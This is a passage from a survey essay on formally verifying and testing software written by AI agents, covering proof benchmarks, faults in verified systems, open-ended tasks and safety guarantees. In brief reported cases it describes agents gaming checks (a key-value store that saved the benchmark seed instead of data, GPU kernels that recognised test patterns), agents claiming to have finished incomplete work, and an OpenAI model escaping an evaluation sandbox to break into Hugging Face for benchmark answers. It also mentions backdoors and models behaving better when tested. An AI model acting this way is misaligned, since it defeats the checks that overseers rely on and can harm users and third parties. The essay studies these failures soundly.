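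Progress was even faster on VeriContest, a set of about a thousand programming competition problems in Rust. When Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51 per cent of the problems but proved the correctness of only 13.82 per cent of the solutions it was given. Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 of their theorems about these problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

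The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof and no feedback, while Opus could check and revise its proofs up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also tested Opus on the original form of the task, which uses Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs using a solver. On the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, Opus succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts. Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but it could not have seen Lean proofs of these theorems, because none existed.

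Proofs about more realistic code are still difficult. Ganguly and colleagues' system proved only 52.7 per cent of 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs, given 30 minutes for each. A proof about such code also has to rule out overflow and invalid list positions, even where they don't affect the mathematical answer. In *AutoSpec* (2026), Opus 5.5 proved 73.0 per cent of 159 tasks, but less than half of the harder group. In *P³* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs with accepted proofs for 74.6 per cent of the Verina tasks, but for only 22.2 per cent of tasks from real software libraries.

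*SeVerus* (2026) found that agents succeed less often and at greater cost when they have less of a project's existing proof material to work from. If an agent writes both the code and the proof, a missing proof is hard to interpret because, as *Vero* (2026) points out, the cause may be incorrect code.

### Formal specifications for real issues

Benchmarks such as VeriContest supply the specification, but a software developer usually starts with a few paragraphs of English. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) created formal specifications, proofs and verified implementations for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench.

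In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. The fix calls an existing function that can return all the points unchanged. The researchers stated the behaviour they needed from this function as an axiom instead of verifying the function.

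A specification had to pass several checks before it was accepted. It had to accept the known fix and reject the original faulty code, along with versions of the correct implementation that contained small deliberate changes, as in mutation testing. Fuzzers looked for inputs that violated the axioms, and AI auditors looked for correct code that the specification rejected and wrong code that it accepted.

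Ma and colleagues first measured how much the ordinary tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8, working without a specification, produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues. For each of these patches, an AI auditor then tried to write a new test that the patch failed and the known fix passed. It succeeded for 134, or 31.5 per cent of the passing patches. The paper mistakenly gives this figure as 26.8 per cent, which is the share of all 500 issues. Because the audit judged patches against the known fix, it may also have rejected some acceptable patches for issues that allow more than one behaviour.

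The table shows how often Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three verification tools.

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0 |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8 to 85.6 |
| The location of the fix | 88.2 |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0 to 96.2 |

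With a correct specification, the agent resolved an average of 95.1 per cent. The specification also shows which functions need changing, but that information alone accounts for only 3.2 points of the improvement. Specifications that the agent wrote itself brought no clear benefit.

The researchers also tried a correct specification in structured English. With it, 97.8 per cent of patches passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0 per cent also passed the audit. With the formal specifications, an average of 94.2 per cent passed the tests, satisfied a proof and matched the verified implementation in the opinion of AI judges. The English specification still helped, since only 58.2 per cent of the unaided patches passed the same audit. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a specification in English brings none of the benefit of a formal one.

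To find out why self-written specifications didn't help, the researchers had AI auditors examine them. On average, 56 per cent passed. The most common fault, in 42.5 per cent of cases, was that the specification left out part of what the issue required. A fix may involve several functions, and an agent that correctly specifies only one of them can prove its code correct and still leave the issue unresolved. In 13.1 per cent of cases, including some that also had the first fault, the specification ruled out behaviour that the issue called for. The specification failed the audit for 92 per cent of unresolved issues and 51 per cent of resolved ones. Difficult issues may lead to both inadequate specifications and failed fixes, so the results with a supplied specification are better evidence that specifications matter.

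The researchers could use the known fix and its tests to write their specifications, but a developer with a new issue has neither. The 95.1 per cent therefore shows how useful a correct specification is without measuring how hard it is to get one.

The proofs leave three gaps that no formal guarantee can close:

- between what people want and the formal specification
- between each axiom and the existing function it describes
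- between the verified implementation and the Python patch that actually runs

Ma and colleagues rely on tests and audits here. For example, they check that the reference implementation matches the real code by comparing the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Two of the verification tools use languages that cannot run in this comparison, so an AI agent first translates the implementation into Python. The researchers consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

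On SWE-bench Pro, where the changes are larger, the method completed 242 of 266 Python tasks with all three tools. Of the rest, 22 failed with every tool because the changes had no effect that a precondition or postcondition could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code.

### Faults in verified software

Testers have repeatedly found faults in software proved correct. CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages come with a machine-checked proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it with Csmith, the generator that later exposed faults in Claude's C compiler, and found six faults in the unverified front end that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. In one, the compiler compared −1 with 0 or 1 as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into a very large number.

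The researchers also found two cases in which CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted this limit, so the proof did not exclude such instructions. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected them. Csmith found no wrong-code faults in the verified optimisation stages in about six years of processor time, though it found faults of this kind in every other compiler the researchers tested.

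*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Eleven were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One system deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept incorrect programs.

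The other two bugs were in specifications. One system was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. They searched for more than eight months without finding a fault in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. But one function generated from verified code crashed when a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

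A more recent example is lean-zip, a file compression program for which AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so other evidence is needed that the compressed output is smaller and in the right format.

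*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent fuzzed lean-zip in 2026. In over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file stated a size of several exabytes, and the code used that number without checking it.

It also found an overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could write far more data than the reserved space could hold. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix.

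The table shows where these faults were. It leaves out a few CompCert crashes whose location Yang and colleagues do not give.

| Software | Specification | Trusted base and other unverified code | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The 14 include the function that ran out of memory, because the proof did not cover memory use. Five systems are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but none of these searches found code that violated a property its developers had proved. The faults occurred where people had assumed something without proof or had specified the wrong thing.

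### Kleppmann and Hatfield-Dodds

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that AI will make formal verification mainstream by removing its main obstacle, the cost. His example is seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its proof is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work per line of C. For most software, the expected cost of bugs to the developer is lower than the cost of such a proof, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

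Kleppmann thinks language models are well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof does no harm. The checker rejects it and the model tries again. He also thinks AI increases the need for proofs, since people would no longer have to review generated code if it came with a proof. The hard part would then be making sure the specification captures what people want, and he expects AI to help with that too.

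The October 2026 results support his argument about cost, at least for short programs with ready-made specifications. A dollar or two per proof is cheap enough for ordinary development. Two of his other claims look too optimistic. He called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker, but Kumar did so about seven months later. He also saw a "manageable risk" in mistakes made when translating English into formal specifications, but in SWE-Proof 44 per cent of the specifications written by a strong model failed the audit.

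Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues the opposite in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a widely used library for property-based testing, in which a programmer states a general property and the library checks it on generated inputs. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he disputes the claim that it could make AI systems safe.

Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the program and the real world. A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the program. Some researchers propose proving that an AI system is safe according to a formal model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds replies that they would still face the same problem, because they would have to show that the model matches the world. As an example, he cites a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA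 synthesis machines are safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough to write that specification, and he estimates that doing so would take a thousand years of progress.

He also argues that neural networks are far too large for current verification tools. Even a small language model contains billions of floating-point numbers, and a proof that treats them as exact real numbers may not hold for the model that runs. He broadly favours using AI to write verified conventional software, but he doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He does not think that restricting AI to use as a tool would remove the danger, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

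Kleppmann and Hatfield-Dodds are mostly talking about different programs. Making proofs take less work helps wherever people can write down what a program should do, and the recent results suggest that this includes a good deal of ordinary software. It doesn't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because it doesn't make specifications any more accurate. A programmer can check the specification of a leap-year function against one section of a statute, but there is nothing comparable to check the DNA machine's specification against.

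## Tasks whose inputs or requirements cannot be listed

A task can be open-ended because it has no specification, as with the DNA machine, because its input domain is unlimited, or because it has no reliable oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. A task may have only one of these features, and each requires different evidence.

| Task | Limited input domain | Reliable oracle | Complete, agreed specification |
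|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year function for 1753 to 9999 | yes | yes | yes |
| C compiler | no | mostly | mostly |
| Choosing the best move in chess | yes | no | yes |
| Making one web page pleasant | yes | no | no |
| Answering any request | no | no | no |

A C compiler must handle programs of any length, but the C standard defines what most of those programs should do, and testers can compare one compiler's results with another's. When the possible inputs are unlimited, a proof is the best evidence of correctness, because test results extend to every input only under a justified assumption about the program being tested.

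Chess has a finite number of positions, roughly 10<sup>44</sup>, and an exact specification: a move is acceptable if no other move leads to a better result when both sides play perfectly. But nobody can work out the right answer for most positions, and complete tables exist only for those with up to seven pieces. Testers can still look for contradictions. For example, if a program rates a position as winning for White, and still does so after the tester swaps the two sides, at least one of the ratings is wrong. A proof doesn't require knowing the right answer for each position, because it starts from the specification. A program that searches every line of play is fairly easy to prove correct, but it would take far too long to choose a move.

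A web page with fixed content on one type of screen has a single input, but visitors may disagree about whether it is pleasant. Surveying a hundred people only measures what those people like. Software can check the requirements that people have agreed on. For example, the main web accessibility standard requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. A page that meets this standard can still be ugly. Somebody has to decide what the page should be like, because neither tests nor proofs can settle a disagreement about that.

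An assistant that answers any request has all three features. Much professional programming also has an incomplete specification. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can act like senior engineers, makes them responsible for a problem instead of giving them a precise request. More than half of the criteria an attempt must meet concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned about a risk. The strongest agents passed only about half of their attempts.

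### Why software passes its checks and fails in use

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe three gaps through which a faulty program can pass its checks:

- The **evaluation gap** is between the checks and the written requirements. The program breaks a requirement under conditions the developers considered, but no check catches it.
- The **requirement gap** is between the written requirements and what people want.
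- The **model gap** is between the conditions the developers assumed and those in real use.

A sound proof can close the evaluation gap, which lets the leap-year function's error for the year 2000 go undetected. It can't close the other two gaps, because it takes the requirements and the assumed conditions as given.

One example is a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had to make the store faster, and its version passed every correctness test at about six times the original speed. The benchmark generated its test values from a starting number called a seed. The agent's program saved the seed instead of the values and recalculated each value when asked, so it would have lost a real customer's data.

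Krentsel and colleagues see both a requirement gap, because nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and a model gap, because the benchmark used predictable values although real ones would be arbitrary. The classification depends on what the developers had written down. If they had included the usual rule that a read returns the last value written, and had allowed for arbitrary values, the same program would have shown an evaluation gap, and a test with unpredictable values would have caught it. An omission like this is easy to repair once somebody notices it, but it is hard to know that no others remain.

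Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that a system operating in an open and changing world is correct. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it. For example, a company might not realise that it wants human approval for large refunds until an agent has issued a four-figure refund. Developers could train a model to predict what people would accept, but even a model that matched every past judgement could be wrong about a new case.

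The model gap has a similar problem. Developers can add detail to their description of the world, but they cannot tell from the description alone whether it includes everything important. The world also changes. For example, a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor may run out of memory after a driver update.

Tests can rest on a false assumption. In July 2026, evaluators ran an OpenAI model on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment they believed was isolated. The model exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions.

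The argument does not apply when people fully specify both the requirement and the relevant conditions. For example, an 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the only requirement may be that it gives the correct sum, wrapping round at 256. Anyone who also cares about the adder's speed, power use or behaviour in heat needs further requirements and assumptions.

Between the adder and the open world, Krentsel and colleagues list four conditions that make the problem more tractable:

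- An authoritative document fixes what people want, as an instruction set does for a processor.
- A stable formal interface limits which parts of the world matter.
- An existing program shows how the new one should behave.
- People have enough data to learn a faithful model of the world.

These conditions narrow the gaps but may not close them. For instance, the existing program may have faults, and comparing the new program with it checks only the inputs somebody tries.

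### Numerical kernels that passed every check

Numerical software meets the first three conditions, but failures still occurred in a programming competition in the summer of 2026. The community GPU MODE invited people and their AI agents to write fast kernels, which are small programs that perform one operation on a graphics processor. One task was QR factorisation, which splits a matrix (a table of numbers) into two simpler ones, Q and R, whose product is the original. The competition checked each kernel on 22 cases, then timed and checked it on 12 more. The winner was 107 times as fast as the baseline, which used a standard routine from the chip maker Nvidia.

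This task has far too many inputs to test, but its oracle is good. A checker can multiply the factors, compare the product with the original matrix, and check that Q has the right form. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) used the competition's checker and input generator to run 1,050 new cases, covering ten kinds of matrix, on each of the top five kernels.

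| Kernel | Failures in the competition's 12 timed cases | Failures in 1,050 new cases | Kinds of matrix with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 | 9 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 | 9 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth-placed kernel failed 34 per cent of the new cases. If the competition's 34 cases had been a random sample of these, the kernel would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. But the competition used a different mix, in which seven of the 12 timed cases were ordinary dense matrices. Entrants could also revise their kernels after seeing the results. The fifth-placed entrant described running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in 15 days.

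Four of the five kernels contained code that recognised patterns produced by the competition's generator. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a certain pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The fourth-placed kernel was designed more safely and used a standard routine for some inputs. That routine passed every time the auditors identified its use, and all three failures came from the kernel's own faster methods.

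Fountoulakis and colleagues did not rerun the QR failures to see whether they recurred. They did rerun the failures in two related competitions, where eight of the ten leading kernels had failures, and reproduced them for seven of the eight. Across all four competitions they audited, 18 of the 20 leading kernels failed on new inputs.

The researchers look to error bounds for a guarantee that extends to untested inputs. An error bound is a mathematical limit on how far a method's result can be from the exact answer, and it holds for every input that satisfies its assumptions. The researchers are building a library of these bounds with machine-checked proofs, but the proofs currently assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to represent. They have not yet established when a real kernel meets that assumption.

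### A version of make that could build very little

The audit could rely on its checker, but the agents in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) had to work out the correct behaviour from manuals. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite ten standard Linux programs in C, without running the originals or looking at their code. One agent turned the manual into a checklist and tests, others wrote the code, and further agents audited the code.

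One of the programs was make, which reads a file of rules and runs the commands that build a piece of software. The new version passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Adding them took about another week.

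The agents' version of less, a program for reading text files, accepted 11 options that had no effect. These options remained after four audits and a suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The tests and the code were also based on the same reading of the manual. The agents in *AgentSWE* likewise sometimes claimed to have finished work that their own records showed was incomplete.

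Even the researchers had no single authority on correct behaviour, because the manual, the original project's tests and the original program sometimes disagreed, and one manual contradicted itself. When the documents and tests did not resolve a question, a person could run the original program and decide which behaviour to follow. Building real software was a better check than the agents' tests because it tested what users need from make, but 18 successful projects are only a sample of the ways make is used.

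Shafique and colleagues' main result is that, when fuzzed, the AI-written programs were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones. They had fewer memory errors but more hangs, such as infinite loops. Fuzzing of this kind detects crashes and hangs, but not wrong or missing results. An option that does nothing will rarely crash, so a program can do well in these tests and still lack features its users need.

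### An AI model as the program under test

A language model is also a program. Its input is a prompt made of tokens, and its output is a reply. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a typical size. The number of different prompts of exactly 100 tokens is then

> 100,000<sup>100</sup> = (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>500</sup>

A billion computers each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> of them. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but even if each token had only ten sensible choices, 10<sup>100</sup> prompts would remain. Skipping the gibberish may also be unsafe, because in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparent nonsense that made several chatbots comply with harmful requests.

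Models also usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one the next time. Many prompts have no reliable oracle, and people disagree about which reply is best.

Evaluators can at least put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves, provided they can recognise the misbehaviour and draw prompts from real use. If they find no misbehaviour in 1,000 replies, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A model that answers a billion prompts a day could still give up to about 3 million bad replies daily at that rate.

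In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a prompt produces a bad reply, even if this is one in a billion, rather than recording only whether a reply was bad. They can estimate it by sampling many replies or, for a fixed harmful sentence, by computing the probability directly from the model. They then measure how this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts as they sample more prompts.

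Let *p* be the probability of a bad reply to the most dangerous prompt expected among *n* prompts. The method assumes that for large *n*

> −ln *p* = *C* / *n*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *C* and *k* are positive constants, which the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the evaluation. In this invented example, −ln *p* halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Prompts | −ln *p* | Chance of a bad reply to the most dangerous prompt |
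|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 20 | 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

An ordinary evaluation of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no bad reply here, yet the trend gives a clear warning.

In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000 prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they cannot serve as a guarantee because they may be wrong by a factor of ten.

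The method also needs two testing hypotheses, that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation and that the trend continues beyond the evaluation. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies makes the first false, and a hidden trigger can make the second false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Such a model is like the program *g* that is wrong for only one untested input. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

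### Networks small enough for proofs

For some small neural networks, proofs can do what these tests cannot. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. This network has two of them:

> *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

Three cases show that its output is between 0 and 1 for every number:

- If *x* is 0 or less, both neurons output zero, so *f*(*x*) = 0.
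- If *x* is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, so *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- If *x* is 1 or more, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

Once we know which neurons are active, the network is a linear formula, and a solver can check its largest and smallest values. But the number of cases to check can double with every neuron.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied this idea to networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype had 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, which are to turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or to do nothing. With 32-bit numbers there are 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, too many to test.

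In principle, 300 neurons give 2<sup>300</sup> cases, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz's tool, Reluplex, considers both the on and off states of a neuron only when it has to. Within a limited range of inputs, many neurons are always on or always off, so the tool can rule out huge numbers of cases together. It proved that, for every input within a stated range of distances and speeds, 42 of the networks never select "do nothing" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The tool also found inputs for which networks violated other desired properties, and it ran out of time on some questions.

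A proof about the networks' advice does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on the sensors, how the aircraft respond and what the other pilot does.

Verification tools have since become much faster, but proofs about large networks usually cover far less. The field's annual competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Competitors had to prove only that small changes to one particular picture would not change the classifier's answer. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but these transformers had a single layer and only picked the largest of a few numbers. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and nobody has proved that one of them never gives a harmful reply.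 Somebody would first have to define "harmful reply" formally, so faster tools alone would not make such a proof possible.

Another approach is to extract the algorithm from the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code. The researchers then translated this code into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. The proof applies to the extracted code, so users get the guarantee only if they run that code instead of the network.

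This works only for skills that people or tools can turn into readable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates this with a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They argue that testing is not enough because its results depend on the conditions of the test. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are weak evidence that the next million will be safe if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars.

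A guarantee in their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces evidence that people can check, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The result can be either a proof that harm is impossible or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Developers can use several world models when they are unsure which is right.

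Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, which gave them a guarantee about the program but not about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent.

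Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that researchers would have to simulate a new virus in a whole human body for years to predict precisely what it would do. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to start from detailed measurements of the body.

One reader replied that the article argues against a stronger claim than some of the proposals make. A company could prove that its DNA machine will never make certain known pathogens, which is a much narrower property than being harmless. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof about that comparison needs no model of the human body. Narrowing the specification in this way answers the objection, but it leaves open whether the list is complete and whether somebody could order harmless-looking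 pieces and join them later.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that a world model cover the effects relevant to the specification, and suggest overstating the possible dangers where it cannot be exact. Suppose a robot arm can reach two metres and a fence keeps people at least three metres away. A model that lets the arm move in every physically possible way is enough to prove that it never touches anyone, so nobody has to model the people or the neural network controlling the arm. But the proof does not cover objects the arm might throw. If the model allowed for those, the company might have to move the fence much further away or stop the arm from carrying anything.

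A later proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), argues that agents can learn world models from experience, with measurable error and a structure simple enough for formal analysis. Krentsel and colleagues reply to ideas of this kind that somebody still has to check the learned model against reality. If that check uses a sample of observations, it has the same limits as any other sample. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee safe decisions. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in an agent's observations, memory, planning or actions can lead to unsafe decisions too.

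The effect of an uncertain model is easy to calculate:

> P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the probability of failure to one in a billion if the model is accurate, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model leaves out something important. The limit on the total probability of failure is then about one in a thousand. Lowering it significantly would require better evidence for the model, since a better proof would hardly change it.

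Dickson is therefore right that a proof cannot by itself guarantee what happens in the physical world, but such models can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail in that time. They attribute the improvement to better theory. Engineers achieved this without modelling every atom, but they had simple requirements, such as carrying a certain load, and more than a century of experience with where their models go wrong. A developer who wants to prove that a general assistant does no harm has neither. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that sound models of physical laws "remain challenging to construct", and that a guarantee may cover only some parts of an AI system.

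## Combining tests with constraints

A developer who cannot prove a whole program correct can often establish a narrower property, such as which values a function may receive, and test the rest. This makes each test more informative. Testers usually have to assume the hypothesis that makes a finite test suite complete, but a compiler or a proof can establish part of it.

### Types that leave fewer inputs

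Suppose a program describes a download with four yes-or-no values: `waiting`, `running`, `finished` and `has_file`. They have 16 combinations, but only three make sense: the download is waiting, it is running, or it has finished and there is a file. A function that turns these values into a message for the user accepts all 16 combinations, but the specification gives no right answer for 13 of them.

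The programmer can replace the four values with one type:

```rust
enum Download { Waiting, Running, Finished }
```

Three tests now cover every input. The compiler rejects any call that passes something else and any `match` on the type that leaves out a case. The reduction grows when a function takes several such values. With two downloads there are 9 possible inputs instead of 256, and with ten, 59,049 instead of about 1.1 trillion.

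The three tests are exhaustive only if nothing else, such as the time or a stored setting, affects the function's answer. Data from outside the program may still arrive as four separate values, so one function has to convert the three valid combinations and reject the 13 invalid ones. That function needs 16 tests. If 20 other functions use the result, the total is 16 + 20 × 3 = 76 tests instead of 20 × 16 = 320.

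Richer types can rule out more errors. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a matrix multiplication whose type requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. The essay also cautions that a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often harder to write than the program.

### Functions that work for every type

A type can also limit what a function does with its inputs. A parametrically polymorphic function accepts values of any type. The consultancy Well-Typed (2015) describes one that takes two values of the same type and returns one value of that type. The function can't add or compare the values, because it has no information about their type. It can only return the first or the second, and one test with two different values shows which it returns for every type. A function written only for pairs of 32-bit numbers could need 2<sup>64</sup>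 tests.

Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, derives a similar rule for lists. Let *r* be a function that turns a list of any type into another list of the same type. It can only rearrange, drop or repeat items, without looking at them. So for any function *a* that converts single items,

> converting every item with *a* and then applying *r* gives the same list as applying *r* and then converting every item with *a*

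Reversing the letters a, b, c and then replacing each with its character code gives 99, 98, 97, and so does replacing them first and then reversing. The order matters for a function that removes odd numbers. Removing them from 1, 2, 3 and then adding 1 to what remains gives 3, but adding 1 first gives 2, 3, 4, which becomes 2, 4. This function has to check whether each item is odd, so it works only for numbers.

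*Testing Polymorphic Properties* (Bernardy, Jansson and Claessen, 2010) uses such rules to choose tests. Suppose *r* is meant to reverse a list, and when tested on 1, 2, 3 it returns 3, 2, 1. For any other three items, let *a* convert 1 into the first item, 2 into the second and 3 into the third. By Wadler's rule, *r* must reverse those items too, so this single test covers every list of three items. Trying all lists of three 32-bit numbers would take 25 trillion years at the earlier rate. The function might still treat lists of seven items differently, so each length needs its own test.

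The same method shows that *n* + 1 tests, one for each place where the new item could go, are enough for a function that inserts an item into a sorted list of *n* different items. Bernot had to assume that such a function behaves the same way whenever its input numbers are in the same relative order. Here the type guarantees this, because the function can compare items only by calling a comparison function it receives as an input.

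The proofs assume that the function always returns and has no side effects. They also fail in a language that lets code inspect a value's type at run time, since a function could then reverse every list except lists of dates.

### Opposing checks on a coding agent

Regehr proposes constraining the agent that writes the code. He wants an automatic check for every quality that matters, so that the agent cannot do any part of the job badly, though he calls this an aspiration.

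His most successful experiment concerned compilers, which work out facts about a program's values before the program runs. The compiler framework LLVM has a "known bits" analysis that records whether each bit of a number must be 0, must be 1 or could be either. A transfer function takes what is known about an operation's inputs and calculates what is known about its result. For example, if two 3-bit numbers both have the form ?01, where ? is an unknown bit, each is 1 or 5. Their sum, ignoring any carry beyond the third bit, is 2 or 6, so the best description of it is ?10.

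| Description of the sum | True of every possible sum | Bits it gives as known |
|---|---|---|
| ??? | yes | 0 |
| 010 | no, because 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 |
| ?10 | yes | 2 |

An agent can pass a soundness check alone, which tests whether the description is always true, by writing a function that always returns "???", leaving every bit unknown. It can pass a precision check alone, which counts the known bits, by filling in every bit regardless of the truth. Each shortcut fails the other check. For 3-bit addition, a tester can check soundness completely, because the 729 pairs of possible descriptions cover only 4,096 additions. Larger numbers require a solver or a proof.

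Regehr found OpenAI's Codex fairly good at writing transfer functions without help. With tools that checked both soundness and precision, it produced better ones than he had seen in any real compiler or in his own group's earlier work, although he gives no figures. Nothing limited their length, and some were very long, so he suggests a size cap as a third check.

A function that lists nothing satisfies the specification for derangements described earlier. A second check could also repair that specification by requiring the right number of results, which is 2 for three different items and 9 for four.

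Regehr also lists qualities that he knows no good way to check automatically:

- architecture, modularity and maintainability
- duplicated or needlessly complex code
- the polish of a graphical interface
- security faults that fuzzers miss, such as misuse of a cryptography library

He concluded in March 2026 that code from agents at the time was generally unsuitable where such qualities matter. Agents have improved since, but that doesn't provide the missing checks, so people still have to judge these qualities themselves.

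### Cedar's model and its production code

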